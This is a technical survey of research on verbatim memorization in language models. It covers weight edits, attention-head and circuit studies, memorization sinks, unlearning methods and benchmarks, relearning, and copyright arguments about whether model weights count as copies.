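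If this is right, memorized text should activate the flat directions more than other text does. In one layer of OLMo-2 7B, the flattest half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text.

### Removing the flat directions

Merullo and colleagues then deleted the flat directions from the model:

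1. Run the model over about 20 million tokens and record the K-FAC statistics used for influence functions. For each weight matrix W, these are A (for its inputs) and S (for the gradients at its output).
2. Find the main directions of variation (eigenvectors) in each. Call the output directions uᵢ and the input directions vⱼ, and the amount of variation along them λᵢ and μⱼ.
3. Estimate the curvature for each pair of directions as λᵢ × μⱼ.
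4. Rewrite W as a sum with one component per pair, W = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
5. Keep the pairs with the highest curvature until they make up 60% of the total, and set every other Cᵢⱼ to zero.

For example, if the λ values are 4 and 1 and the μ values are 3 and 1, the four pairs have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first pair alone provides 60% of the total of 20, so the edit deletes the other three.

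The researchers applied this to two of the MLP matrices in each of three layers. They used known memorized passages to choose the layers and the 60% threshold, but they could find the flat directions without knowing which texts the model had memorized.

The table compares the results for OLMo-2 7B with those of BalancedSubnet, which learns which individual weights to switch off, using examples of text to forget and text to retain. Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty about ordinary text. A perplexity of 19 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens.

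| Version of the model | Training passages recited exactly | Historical quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The original model scores almost 100% because the researchers chose passages it could recite. The training passages came from the same collection as the examples used to train BalancedSubnet and adjust the curvature edit. Neither method had used the quotations. BalancedSubnet had mostly learned to suppress text like its examples. The curvature edit suppressed the quotations too, which suggests it removes something many memorized passages share.

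The last row weakens the case for curvature in particular. Its edit uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to split a matrix into components according to how strongly they amplify their input, then deletes the weakest. This requires no text or gradients. The SVD edit did almost as well as the curvature edit on the 7-billion-weight model, but on a 1-billion-weight model it left 39.6% of the quotations intact, compared with 27.7% for the curvature edit. Merullo and colleagues suggest the two methods may partly pick out the same directions, but did not test this directly.

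Both edits also did some harm. The rise in perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84 corresponds to about 0.18 more loss per token on ordinary text. The separation was cleaner in an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its pictures. The edit reduced the share of wrong labels the classifier reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised its accuracy on new pictures from 67.0% to 71.7%. Random labels teach a classifier nothing useful, so removing them should do no harm, whereas much of the text that a language model memorizes is ordinary language.

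### What the arithmetic loss means

The edit harmed some abilities much more than others. The next table gives the edited model's accuracy as a share of the original's.

| Task | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Mathematics that relies on arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

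The model could still find an answer in a supplied text but was worse at recalling one from its weights. Accuracy fell most on rare facts, dropping by 78% for the names of companies' chief executives, and hardly changed on common facts, such as countries' largest cities. The model would therefore probably still recall the capital of France after the edit, even though no rule generates that fact.

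The edit seems to have damaged the model's calculation more than its reasoning. In a word problem about three flocks of sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as the original had, but then wrote that 20 + 80 + 160 = 220. On a harder exam, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

One explanation is that the model stores sums much as it stores quotations. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary by Merullo and colleagues' company, Goodfire, compares this to people's reliance on memorized multiplication tables. The other is that the model calculates sums, but with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They cite one study in which models added numbers using trigonometry and another in which models relied on a collection of rules of thumb.

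The edit doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because a direction is flat if it matters for little of the text, regardless of what it does. A general rule that few texts call for, such as the scoring rules of an obscure card game, could also depend on flat directions. The licence header, which occurs in thousands of files, might depend on sharper ones.

Adding larger numbers would be a better test. One of the arithmetic tests used two-digit numbers, which form only 8,100 ordered pairs, few enough for a model to store. Six-digit numbers form 810 billion. If a model could add unfamiliar pairs of six-digit numbers before the edit but not after it, the edit must have damaged a procedure.

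### Reciting with general machinery

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, argue that recitation is closely linked to general language ability. They continued training two copies of each of several partly trained Pythia models on the same data, but added new passages at regular intervals to one copy's data. The passages came from web pages published after the Pile was compiled. Any large difference between the two copies should therefore come from those passages.

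Models that had already trained for longer memorized longer stretches of text after the same number of exposures. They also generally memorized natural passages better than the same tokens in random order. If a model stored text in a separate list of tokens, we would not expect its general ability or word order to matter so much.

A single exposure had little effect. Even when the effect peaked, a model with 6.9 billion weights reproduced only about 12 tokens of a natural passage and 5 of a shuffled one. The experiment used batches of 128 texts, and one text has less influence in batches of 1,024, the size used in Pythia's original training. The researchers also examined rare passages that the finished model could recite and found that they were filled-in templates, variants of other texts, number sequences and other patterns, or combinations of common phrases.

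One experiment tested what triggers recitation by replacing the model's internal state at one point in the prompt with a state from random text, then checking whether the model still produced the next memorized token. No single internal state held the whole passage, and many later tokens did not depend on the prompt in this way. A closing bracket, for instance, depended on the opening bracket before it, as it would in any text.

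Their most detailed experiment copied internal states from the exposed model into the control. For a given MLP, they measured how often the control then produced the next memorized token under three conditions:

- p_none: the control's MLP works from its own input.
- p_in: the control's MLP receives the exposed model's input but processes it with its own weights.
- p_out: the control also receives the output of the exposed model's MLP.

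In each case, they also copied the surrounding states. They then calculated

share reproduced by the control's weights = (p_in − p_none) ÷ (p_out − p_none)

If the three rates are 10%, 40% and 60%, the share is (40 − 10) ÷ (60 − 10) = 0.6. This means weights that were never trained on the passage can do 60% of what the exposed model's MLP does.

The share was above 50% for most of the attention and MLP parts. It was only about 30% for a few parts in the early layers, which probably hold more of the information specific to the passages. The control predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens even without copying. But copying the states from one layer almost never made the control produce four memorized tokens in a row.

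Huang and colleagues conclude that "verbatim memorization" is "something of a misnomer", because a model memorizes abstract internal states and fills in part of the passage by ordinary prediction. The experiments support this account, at least in the 160-million-weight model in which the team copied the states. But they don't rule out that the model stored the wording. The control model has almost the same general abilities but cannot recite the passages, so the exposed model's weights must contain further information about the passages' exact wording, in whatever form.

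### Heads and circuits

Some researchers have found small parts of a model that it needs in order to recite memorized text. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) defines a circuit as a small subset of a model's connections that is enough to reproduce a particular behaviour. The researchers began with 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo 125M could complete exactly. They shortened each prompt until the model no longer followed the memorized text, then studied its processing around that point.

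Some circuits with at most 5% of the model's connections kept at least 85% of its performance on these comparisons. Circuits that could start a recitation could also continue it, but circuits for continuing a recitation could not start one. Circuits that blocked recitation on Wikipedia also worked on code, emails and general web pages, but the circuits that caused recitation depended more on the type of text.

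Many of the examples are brief biographies of athletes, with phrases like "is a Polish weightlifter". Wikipedia has many articles of this form, so the circuits may partly be selecting among common continuations instead of retrieving a particular article.

Other studies link recitation to individual attention heads. According to Lasy and colleagues, Stoehr and colleagues (2024) found a head in the same model that focuses on rare tokens and plays an important part in recitation. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* reports that disabling one head stopped recitation in Pythia models with up to a billion weights. Setting a tiny share of the internal weights to zero also stopped it, including in larger models, and only slightly raised the loss on comparison passages.

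Such results don't show that the head contains the stored text, because a head that picks out the rare words in a prompt could be necessary for finding a passage stored elsewhere.

Memorization appears less localized when many heads are removed at once. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, searched for heads that GPT-2 XL could do without when predicting Wikipedia text. Removing 729 of its 1,200 heads reduced the number of passages it recited from 5,540 to 473 and improved its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing the same number of heads at random reduced recitation slightly more, but raised perplexity to 146.82.

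When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose heads using a different benchmark, they got a different set, and removing it also suppressed recitation. They infer that memorization is distributed across the attention heads. Recitation may also be fragile, since one wrong token makes an exact match fail. On memorized passages, the margin between the original model's first and second choices of token was much wider than usual, and pruning roughly halved it. But they did not compare memorized passages with equally predictable text that the model had not memorized, so the effect may not be specific to memorization.

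### Differences between model families

Most of these experiments used Pythia or GPT-Neo, and important components are in different places in different model families. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) compared 20 models from six families. They disabled attention heads one at a time and recorded how much each memorized passage changed.

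Passages of the same type, such as code, largely depended on the same heads. Passages of different types shared fewer heads, but usually more than expected by chance. In the 32-billion-weight OLMo 3, about 1.4% of the heads ranked in the most important fifth for every type of text. Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads may serve memorization itself. However, they ranked heads only by their effect on memorized passages, so some may be necessary for producing any text, memorized or not.

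The distribution of important heads across layers was similar for models of different sizes within a family but differed between families. In Pythia 12B, for example, the heads that mattered for many types of text became steadily rarer after the early and middle layers, while OLMo 2 13B had more of them in later layers too. The researchers attribute these differences to the way each family was trained and conclude that there is no universal structure for memorization. An edit that works on one family may therefore have to target different layers in another.

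Some findings did hold across model families. When the researchers added noise to the early internal states, later layers partly corrected it, but less well for memorized passages than for others. This fits the idea that recall of exact wording depends on narrow, easily disturbed paths. Larger models also tended to memorize proportionally more free-form prose and less code and other highly structured text, as we would expect if better knowledge of language makes prose easier to store.

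### How passages enter the weights

The order in which a model learns things could explain why stored text and general ability become entangled. *Don't Forget!* breaks down the effect of each training update on a passage:

change in loss = −(sensitivity of the passage × size of the update × cosine of the angle between them)

The cosine is positive when an update makes the passage more probable, negative when the update makes it less probable, and zero when the update does not change its probability.

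For passages that Pythia 1B memorized after more than five copies, the cosine with the updates from their own text was 0.3 to 0.4 through most of training. It was about 0.25 for memorized passages with fewer copies and 0.18 for passages the model did not memorize. Updates from other texts tended to oppose the frequently copied passages, especially in the lowest layers, but had almost no net effect on the rarer ones. This helps explain why a model needs many copies of some passages, which the rest of training would otherwise erase, and only a few of others.

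The opposing push was weaker in larger models. *Extending Memorization Dynamics in Pythia Models from Instance-Level Insights* (2025), however, reports that forgetting of previously memorized passages increases with model size. The findings may differ because a model can stop reproducing a passage exactly while still giving it a high probability.

By step 10,000, less than a tenth of the way through training, Pythia 1B predicted more than 80% of the tokens in passages it would eventually memorize. It also predicted slightly more than half as many tokens in the comparison passages, so ordinary prediction must account for part of the 80%. The model's score on a grammar test first levelled off at about the same time.

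Wang and colleagues found a clearer order in their artificial languages, where models learned the grammar first. In one of these languages, every token of type M is followed by one of type N. The researchers gave the models invented tokens with internal representations between those of real ones. Early in training, the models predicted an N token after any invented token close to the centre of the M tokens. After 500,000 steps, the largest model had lost part of this general category. It no longer predicted an N token even after an invented token at the exact centre, though it still usually did so after real M tokens.

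That model was trained repeatedly on a small dataset, whereas Pythia kept receiving new text. New text should make it harder for stored examples to replace general knowledge. In *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) also trained models repeatedly on the same data. Their models memorized different parts of a mixed dataset in separate bursts, in a consistent order. Easily learned patterns tended to help with unseen text, but more complex ones did not. When the data had few or no patterns, larger models sometimes memorized later than smaller ones, which the researchers call "overthinking". These results suggest that models look for regularities even in text they end up memorizing.

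### Memorization sinks

If ordinary training causes the entanglement, a different training method might prevent it. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first checked which kinds of text become entangled. They trained one model on 20,000 short stories that each appeared once and 100 that each appeared 128 times. For comparison, they trained another on data in which random tokens accompanied the repeated stories. They then looked for the neurons (individual units in the MLPs) most responsible for the memorized text and switched them off.

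With the better of two search methods, this removed most of the memorized random tokens and did little harm, but the natural stories were much harder to remove. The paper also proves that, in a simplified linear network, gradient descent (the standard training procedure) does not reach the solution that separates memorized features from general ones. It tends to reuse existing features because this requires smaller weights.

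Simply assigning repeated texts to their own neurons didn't work. Repeated stories updated only one group of neurons, and all other stories updated the rest. The model learned less about language in general because most of its neurons could not learn from the repeated stories. Removing the memorization neurons afterward still damaged the model because the other neurons had adapted to their presence.

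A memorization sink avoids both problems. In the small experiments, every text trained the same 70% of the MLP neurons. The remaining 30% formed a pool of sink neurons, and each text activated its own fixed selection from the pool. Training on other texts keeps overwriting what the shared neurons have stored about a particular story, but it changes that story's sink neurons less often. The story's wording therefore accumulates in its sink neurons, and training then stores less of it in the shared neurons. After training, the developer deletes the whole pool.

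Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, trained on one and two billion tokens. After ordinary training, loss was far lower on repeated stories than on new ones. Removing the sinks eliminated at least half of that gap, and the models predicted new text about as well as ordinarily trained models that had seen the same repetitions. The entanglement therefore results at least partly from how developers normally train models, though a substantial part of the gap remained. They did not check whether a determined attacker could still extract the stories.

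The method needs to recognize each repetition of a text so that the same neurons are activated every time. It tolerated errors in 10% of the repetitions but worked much less well when half had errors. This would be a serious problem on web data, where a passage can have thousands of slightly altered versions. A system that treated each version as a new text would spread the passage's wording over many sinks.

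### Many passages at once or one at a time

The two views mostly concern different questions. Merullo and colleagues asked whether memorized passages, taken together, rely more than other text on rarely used directions in the weights, while Huang and colleagues asked whether a single passage has its own mechanism. A passage could depend both on many rarely used directions spread over several layers and on general machinery for grammar and for finding rare words. Goodfire similarly describes memories as sharing a region of the curvature spectrum, but not necessarily a layer or an attention head.

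The curvature edit therefore can't show whether a model has memorized a particular novel. It suppresses recitation in general and can't distinguish the novel's wording from everything else in the flat directions.

Researchers still disagree about how much suppressing recitation harms a model. Huang and colleagues expect that it will be very difficult to do without making the model worse. The curvature edit fits that expectation in that it raised perplexity and impaired rare facts and arithmetic, but it left logic scores almost unchanged, which shows that the damage can be quite selective. The improved perplexity after pruning attention heads is possible evidence against that expectation, but Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro reported the improvement only for the kind of text they had used to choose the heads, so the pruned model may have lost abilities they did not measure.

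How easily a memorized text can be isolated in the weights also depends on the text. The random string should be among the easiest to isolate because it shares little with ordinary language, and a book's famous first page should be harder. Tests that use only random strings will therefore tend to make removal look easier than it is for books.

These experiments identify memorized text by its wording, so they do not show how a model stores a retold plot. The results for facts suggest that removing the flat directions would damage a model's knowledge of an obscure novel's plot more than its knowledge of a famous novel's plot, because the model would have learned the obscure plot from only a few texts.

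## Unlearning a text, a fact or a skill

Deleting rarely used directions from a model's weights suppresses recitation in general. Unlearning aims more narrowly to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained model and leave everything else intact. People want this for different reasons, and a method that serves one purpose can fail another.

A novelist whose book a model recites wants the wording removed but has no claim on the ideas. Someone whose home address a model gives out wants the fact removed in every wording, because a paraphrase does the same harm. A safety team wants a dangerous ability removed and cares little whether the model can still recite a particular sentence. Researchers have built separate tests for these aims. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses TOFU (questions about invented authors) for privacy,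 MUSE (news and novels) for copyright, and WMDP for hazardous knowledge.

### The retraining standard

The usual standard is a model trained from scratch without the texts to be deleted, which researchers call the forget set. Training involves random choices, so the comparison is between the probabilities of ending up with particular weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization*, give the formal version. For every set S of possible weights,

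P(unlearned weights fall in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained weights fall in S) + ζ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and ζ are both 0, unlearning and retraining produce every outcome equally often. If ε is 0.1 and ζ is 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Nobody can check this directly for a large language model, so researchers compare how the two models behave.

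The standard concerns the influence of the listed texts, so a retrained model may still produce one of them if other data support it. For example, the models that Liu and colleagues retrained without any exact copies of certain passages still completed many of them. A model that has perfectly unlearned one website's copy of the Sixth Amendment should still recite the amendment. The novelist would therefore have to list every site that quotes the book. Someone who wants a model to unlearn a fact would have to list every document from which the model could infer it, which may be impossible.

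A developer can also stop a model from producing a text without removing the text's influence. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) calls this suppression rather than removal, and warns that treating the two as the same causes confusion about what unlearning can do for legal compliance.

Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, provide a clear case of suppression. They compare the model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the texts in question, and calculate for each token

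signal = log P(token) under the model − log P(token) under the reference

If the training data contain "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models predict "is", so that word's signal is near zero, but the digits score high. The researchers use the high-scoring tokens to find patterns in the model's internal states that tend to accompany recitation. As the model generates text, a program checks for those patterns and adjusts the internal state whenever one is strong enough. The method reduced recitation about as well as strong alternatives and used 1% to 10% of the compute of methods that retrain the weights.

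Suppression does not change the weights, so anyone who has them can switch it off. It may be enough for a novelist if the company keeps the weights private, but it offers little protection once people can download the model.

### Wording and knowledge as separate scores

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) designed MUSE to measure the loss of wording and the loss of knowledge separately. They started with models that had not trained on the relevant texts and fine-tuned two versions of each. The first version trained on the forget set and the texts to retain. The second, which serves as the retrained model, trained only on the texts to retain. In one test, both sets were BBC news articles. In the other, the forget set was the Harry Potter series and the retained texts came from a fan wiki about it.

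The two main scores both use ROUGE, the measure of shared words in the same order:

wording score = average ROUGE between the model's continuations of the deleted passages and the true continuations

knowledge score = average ROUGE between the model's answers to questions about the passages and the correct answers

The table gives some of the results on a scale of 0 to 100. NPO stands for negative preference optimization, and Who's Harry Potter is a method named after its first application.

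| Test and model | Wording | Knowledge | Knowledge of retained texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| News, retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| News, NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| News, NPO with training on retained texts | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| Books, before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Books, retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Books, Who's Harry Potter | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

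The retrained models, which never trained on the deleted passages, show what successful unlearning would look like. Their wording scores are still well above 0 because any sensible continuation shares some words with the true one. A score of 0 is therefore a sign of damage, and NPO on its own had also erased the model's knowledge of the retained articles.

NPO trains the model to make the deleted text less probable. Its loss for a text is

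loss = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where r is the text's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. The strength of the push on the text's log probability is 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β). This is 1 at the start, the same as in gradient ascent, a simpler method that just reverses ordinary training. With β = 0.1, the value used in MUSE, the push falls to about 0.013 once the log probability has dropped by 50. Gradient ascent would keep pushing at full strength. The fading is meant to prevent damage, but here it was not enough without further training on the retained articles.

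With that training, the wording score fell far below the retrained model's, while the knowledge score made only 30% of the necessary drop. The Who's Harry Potter method trains a copy of the model further on the books, then lowers the original's probabilities for tokens that the copy predicts more strongly. If the original gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the copy gives it 0.7, the adjusted probability might be 0.3. The result was even more lopsided, with the wording score making 96% of the necessary drop and the knowledge score 12%. A novelist who wants the text removed might accept that, but it would be useless to someone trying to remove a private fact.

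Later papers often combine the scores into one. *GROM* (2026), for example, reports a final score of 55.93 on the news test for a method that needs no repeated fine-tuning, compared with 49.81 for an improved version of NPO. Readers can't tell from a combined score whether the gain came from removing wording, removing knowledge or doing less damage to other abilities.

Even a low knowledge score may only mean that the model has stopped answering questions. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small GPT-2 models on 10,000 invented biographies and on questions about half of the people. They then tried to make the models unlearn one detail, such as the employer, for some of the others, using only questions and answers. In the smallest model, accuracy on those questions fell below 20%. But when given the start of a biography, the model often still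 filled in the employer, especially for people whose biographies had appeared ten times as often in training. The biographies varied in phrasing, so the model was not just repeating memorized sentences.

In another version, they trained the models to answer "I don't know". Accuracy at completing the biographies never fell below 98%, so the models had learned a new way to respond to questions but kept almost all the facts. With the other methods, the difference in accuracy between questions and biographies grew with model size.

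All these tests may also be too easy, because the models learned the material by fine-tuning shortly before the researchers tried to remove it. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared fine-tuned knowledge with knowledge from the original training in models that handle images as well as text, and found that the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed much more quickly. It suggests that facts added later are less connected to the model's other knowledge, and that reversing the fine-tuning may be enough to remove them.

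### Style after the exact matches have gone

Scharrenberg and Sun used NPO on the models they had trained to recite Dutch literature. The forget set contained about 130 excerpts, covering every book by some authors and single books by others. Exact matches on these excerpts fell to zero. The scores for writing style and narrative voice fell from almost 1 to between 0.25 and 0.35, still above the averages before fine-tuning (0.18 in English and 0.08 in Dutch).

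Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that some of the authors' style remained in the model. It may have, but this comparison too is weakened by the change of prompts from general themes to the training questions. The training questions asked for a scene in the style of a particular work or author and mentioned characters, settings or events from the source, so even a model that had never trained on the book could score higher on them than on general themes. A better comparison would be a model fine-tuned only on the retained books and given the same questions.

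The paper also describes a statistical test of whether unlearning returned the models to their original state, but the table of results compares the unlearned models with the fine-tuned ones, and only on the retained books. In that table, the share of retained excerpts that the English model recited exactly fell from 100% to 55%, so unlearning some books disturbed the model's memory of others.

The averages also hide some close matches. GPT-5-nano still rated some outputs produced after unlearning as very similar or nearly identical to the deleted source in their characters or fictional world. One such output could be enough for an author to complain, even if the average output has little in common with the book.

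### When forgotten material returns

If unlearning has only suppressed a text, further training may bring it back. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites work by Hu and colleagues in which training on a small amount of harmless, loosely related data restored much of a model's earlier behaviour. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports the same tendency with data that contain none of the unlearned passages, and identifies syntax as a hidden cause. Companies routinely fine-tune models for new uses, so they can bring back a suppressed text by accident.

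Recovery alone does not prove suppression, because a retrained model might also learn the missing material quickly, particularly if the new data contain hints of it. A fair comparison gives a retrained model the same further training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues made this kind of comparison with image classifiers, measuring how well each could recover a deleted class of pictures through limited changes to its weights. Every unlearning method they tried except fine-tuning produced models that differed clearly from the retrained one. They therefore propose judging a model by what it can easily relearn as well as by what it does now.

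*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied networks that had learned logical clauses. After the researchers erased one clause, training on unrelated clauses could restore it. During this further training, the weights consistently moved along the same line as during the erasure. This suggests that the training was partly undoing the erasure, since random drift would have moved the weights in many different directions.

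These results make it hard to trust any score taken straight after unlearning. However, most of them come from small networks or from models that learned the target material by fine-tuning, and *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* explicitly limits its explanation to fine-tuned knowledge.

### Dangerous abilities

The retraining standard is hardest to apply to an ability. It compares a model with one retrained without the relevant data, so someone must first decide which data are relevant. A developer can search for a novel by its title or text, but an ability may draw on thousands of documents, many of them harmless and useful for other purposes.

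Most methods therefore aim to change the model's behaviour. In one, Zare Zade and colleagues first make a copy of the model and make its attention to earlier tokens less selective by dividing the attention scores by a number called the temperature. If two earlier tokens have scores of 4 and 0, the first normally receives 98% of the attention. A temperature of 4 reduces the scores to 1 and 0, and the first token's share to 73%. In their tests, this made names and other factual words much harder to predict but affected grammatical words less. They then train the original model to imitate the copy on the forget set only, so that it still writes fluently but without the facts.

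When Zare Zade and colleagues used their method to remove 20 of the 200 invented authors in TOFU, their measure of forgetting rose from 3.2 to 78.7 out of 100, while general usefulness fell only from 75.9 to 73.8. NPO, with the same training on retained data, produced nearly as much forgetting, but usefulness fell to 56.6. They report that their method also did better than the alternatives in most of their other tests, which included WMDP. Failing a set of questions is only weak evidence that a model has lost an ability, because the biography experiment shows that a model can fail questions and keep the knowledge behind them.

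The alternative is to filter the data before training. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* notes that removal methods typically work this way. A model trained on the filtered data meets the retraining standard because it never trained on the deleted documents. Further training can't restore what the model never learned, though it can teach the same material from new sources.

A filter must catch documents that paraphrase the unwanted content, and stricter filters delete more harmless text. Even the strictest filter that Liu and colleagues tried, which deleted almost a third of the training text, did not remove every fact. A model may also combine facts from permitted documents into something that none of them states. Filtering therefore works better for specialized knowledge found in few places than for an ability that follows from general competence in a science. It also does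 not help with an existing model unless the developer retrains it.

### Deleting a text without the rest of the data

Many unlearning methods use only the trained model and the forget set, which is convenient because the person handling a request may not have the original training data. Radić and colleagues prove that no such method can always match retraining.

Their argument uses two datasets that produce the same model. The learner described earlier stores only the smallest positive example, so if one dataset's positive examples are 3, 7 and 60 and another's are 3, 50 and 60, it stores 3 both times. After deleting the 3, retraining would give 7 for the first dataset and 50 for the second. But a forget-only method receives the same model and the same deletion request in both cases, so it must treat them alike and can't be right about both.

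The same thing happens with ridge regression, a standard way of fitting numbers to data. In a simple version, the model keeps one number per category:

fitted value = sum of the labels ÷ (number of examples + λ)

Here, λ is a fixed constant that keeps the values small. Suppose λ is 1 and every label is +1 or −1. A category with one example of each kind has a fitted value of 0, and so does a category with three of each. After deleting a single +1, retraining would give −1/2 in the small category and −1/6 in the large one. Computing these new values requires the number of examples in each category, which the fitted value of 0 does not contain. Radić and colleagues show that for datasets of this general kind, a model that supports such deletions must store information about its training data in proportion to the number of examples, although the ordinary fitted values reveal nothing about that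 data.

To support such deletions, a model must store extra information, which is a privacy risk because it could itself leak. A developer can avoid this by keeping the data, or suitable summaries of them, outside the model.

The proofs concern guarantees that cover every dataset and every request, so they don't rule out success on particular requests. Nobody has worked them out for modern language models. Radić and colleagues suggest that forget-only methods succeed when the request is easy, when the model changes little after a deletion, when something substitutes for the missing data, or when researchers accept a weaker standard than retraining. The collapse of plain NPO on MUSE is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because a poorly controlled method could cause the same damage even if the model held all the necessary information.

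### Whether memorization scores predict what can be unlearned

*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) claims that Feldman's memorization score is enough to predict which texts will be hard to unlearn. The reasoning is that highly memorized examples tend to be unusual ones that a model learns late and with many updates, so removing them should also take many updates.

There is good evidence for this outside language models. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) summarizes experiments by Zhao and colleagues on image classifiers, in which unlearning worked better on examples with low memorization scores than on those with high scores. This is true by definition for the lowest scores, because a model that predicts an example equally well without training on it has nothing to unlearn. *Re-understanding Graph Unlearning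 through Memorization* (2026) also found the score a reliable guide to unlearning in networks that classify the nodes of a graph.

Language models complicate the claim because their training data contain so many copies. Krishnan and colleagues tried to unlearn countries' capitals from OLMo-7B, whose training data are public, and found that capitals often mentioned alongside their country were harder to remove than rarely mentioned ones. The capital of France should therefore be among the hardest facts to remove, yet each document that states it would have a memorization score close to 0, as a single copy of a famous page does. The score could be useful here only if it were computed by leaving out all the documents that support the fact together.

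Even then, it would not predict how much damage removal does. The random tokens used by Ghosal and colleagues should score at least as high as the natural stories, which occurred equally often, because a model that had not trained on the tokens could hardly predict them at all. Yet the stories were much harder to remove without harm. This would be expected if, as Huang and colleagues argue, a model recites ordinary prose with the same mechanisms it uses to write.

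Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, predict difficulty from the connections a model uses to produce each text. They compare these connections with those for a set of easy examples and a set of hard ones:

difficulty = (1 − similarity to easy) ÷ [(1 − similarity to easy) + (1 − similarity to hard)]

A text with a similarity of 0.8 to the easy set and 0.6 to the hard set would score 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.33, which puts it nearer the easy end. On TOFU, average unlearning success was 57.8 out of 100 for the standard forget set, 61.1 for texts the formula rated easy and 43.7 for those it rated hard. The hard texts relied more on connections in the later layers, and unlearning them did more harm to the rest of the model.

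The formula seems to pick out difficult texts, but not entirely in advance. Cheng and colleagues had to run unlearning and see which texts survived it before they could identify the easy and hard examples. The formula also doesn't measure memorization, since two texts that a model has memorized equally well can rely on different connections.

Counterfactual memorization is more useful for setting a target. For the rare letter in the earlier example, unlearning should lower accuracy from 95% to 35%, and a method that lowers it further has overshot. How hard the target is to reach depends on other things, especially how many documents support the text and how much it resembles the model's other output.

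## Copyright and privacy audits

An author or patient who wants a company to make its model unlearn a text may first have to prove that the company used the text or that the model still contains it. Evidence for one may not help prove the other. Download records can establish that a developer trained on a novel, but not that the model can recite any of it. A perfect recitation shows that the wording is in the weights, but the model may have learned it from quotations online. Copyright lawyers also have to decide whether a particular output copies the work, which requires different evidence.

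### When weights count as a copy

The US Copyright Act defines copies as material objects that hold a work in fixed form, and from which people can perceive or reproduce it "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". A DVD is therefore a copy of a film, although nobody can watch the film by looking at the disc. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model's weights can be a copy in the same way. On their definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data if

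1. it is possible to reconstruct from the model
2. an exact or near-exact copy
3. of a substantial portion
4. of that specific piece of training data.

Cooper and Grimmelmann use "reconstruction" for any way of recovering a text from a model, even one that doesn't use the model's ordinary procedure for generating output. "Extraction" is narrower, because a user must deliberately get the model to generate the copy. "Regurgitation" is when a model generates a copy, whatever the user intended. They conclude that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it in the legal sense from the end of training, before anyone has prompted it, but they take no position on whether such a copy infringes.

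The main example comes from the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Given part of an article about taxi licences, GPT-4 continued it for several paragraphs. It dropped the word "signature" from "signature yellow cabs", wrote "medallions" where the article had "cabs", and left out a short paragraph about the city's revenue. An exact-match test on the whole passage would not flag this output, although it is clearly a near-exact copy.

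OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the model. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the newspaper's argument by saying that a toothpick contains the article too, if one measures exactly the right part and translates the length into English. But the person measuring would have to supply the article. If an article takes 3,000 bits to encode, someone must specify the point on the toothpick with 3,000 bits of precision, and measuring to the nearest atom would give at most about 30 bits. The newspaper's prompts were earlier passages from its articles and did not contain the paragraphs that GPT-4 went on to write, so most of that wording must have come from the model.

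Lemley and Cooper expect courts to adopt a narrower test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract in outputs. They find the statute and earlier cases "largely unhelpful" and consider the result they predict unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the cases they discuss, but had no clients as of July 2026.

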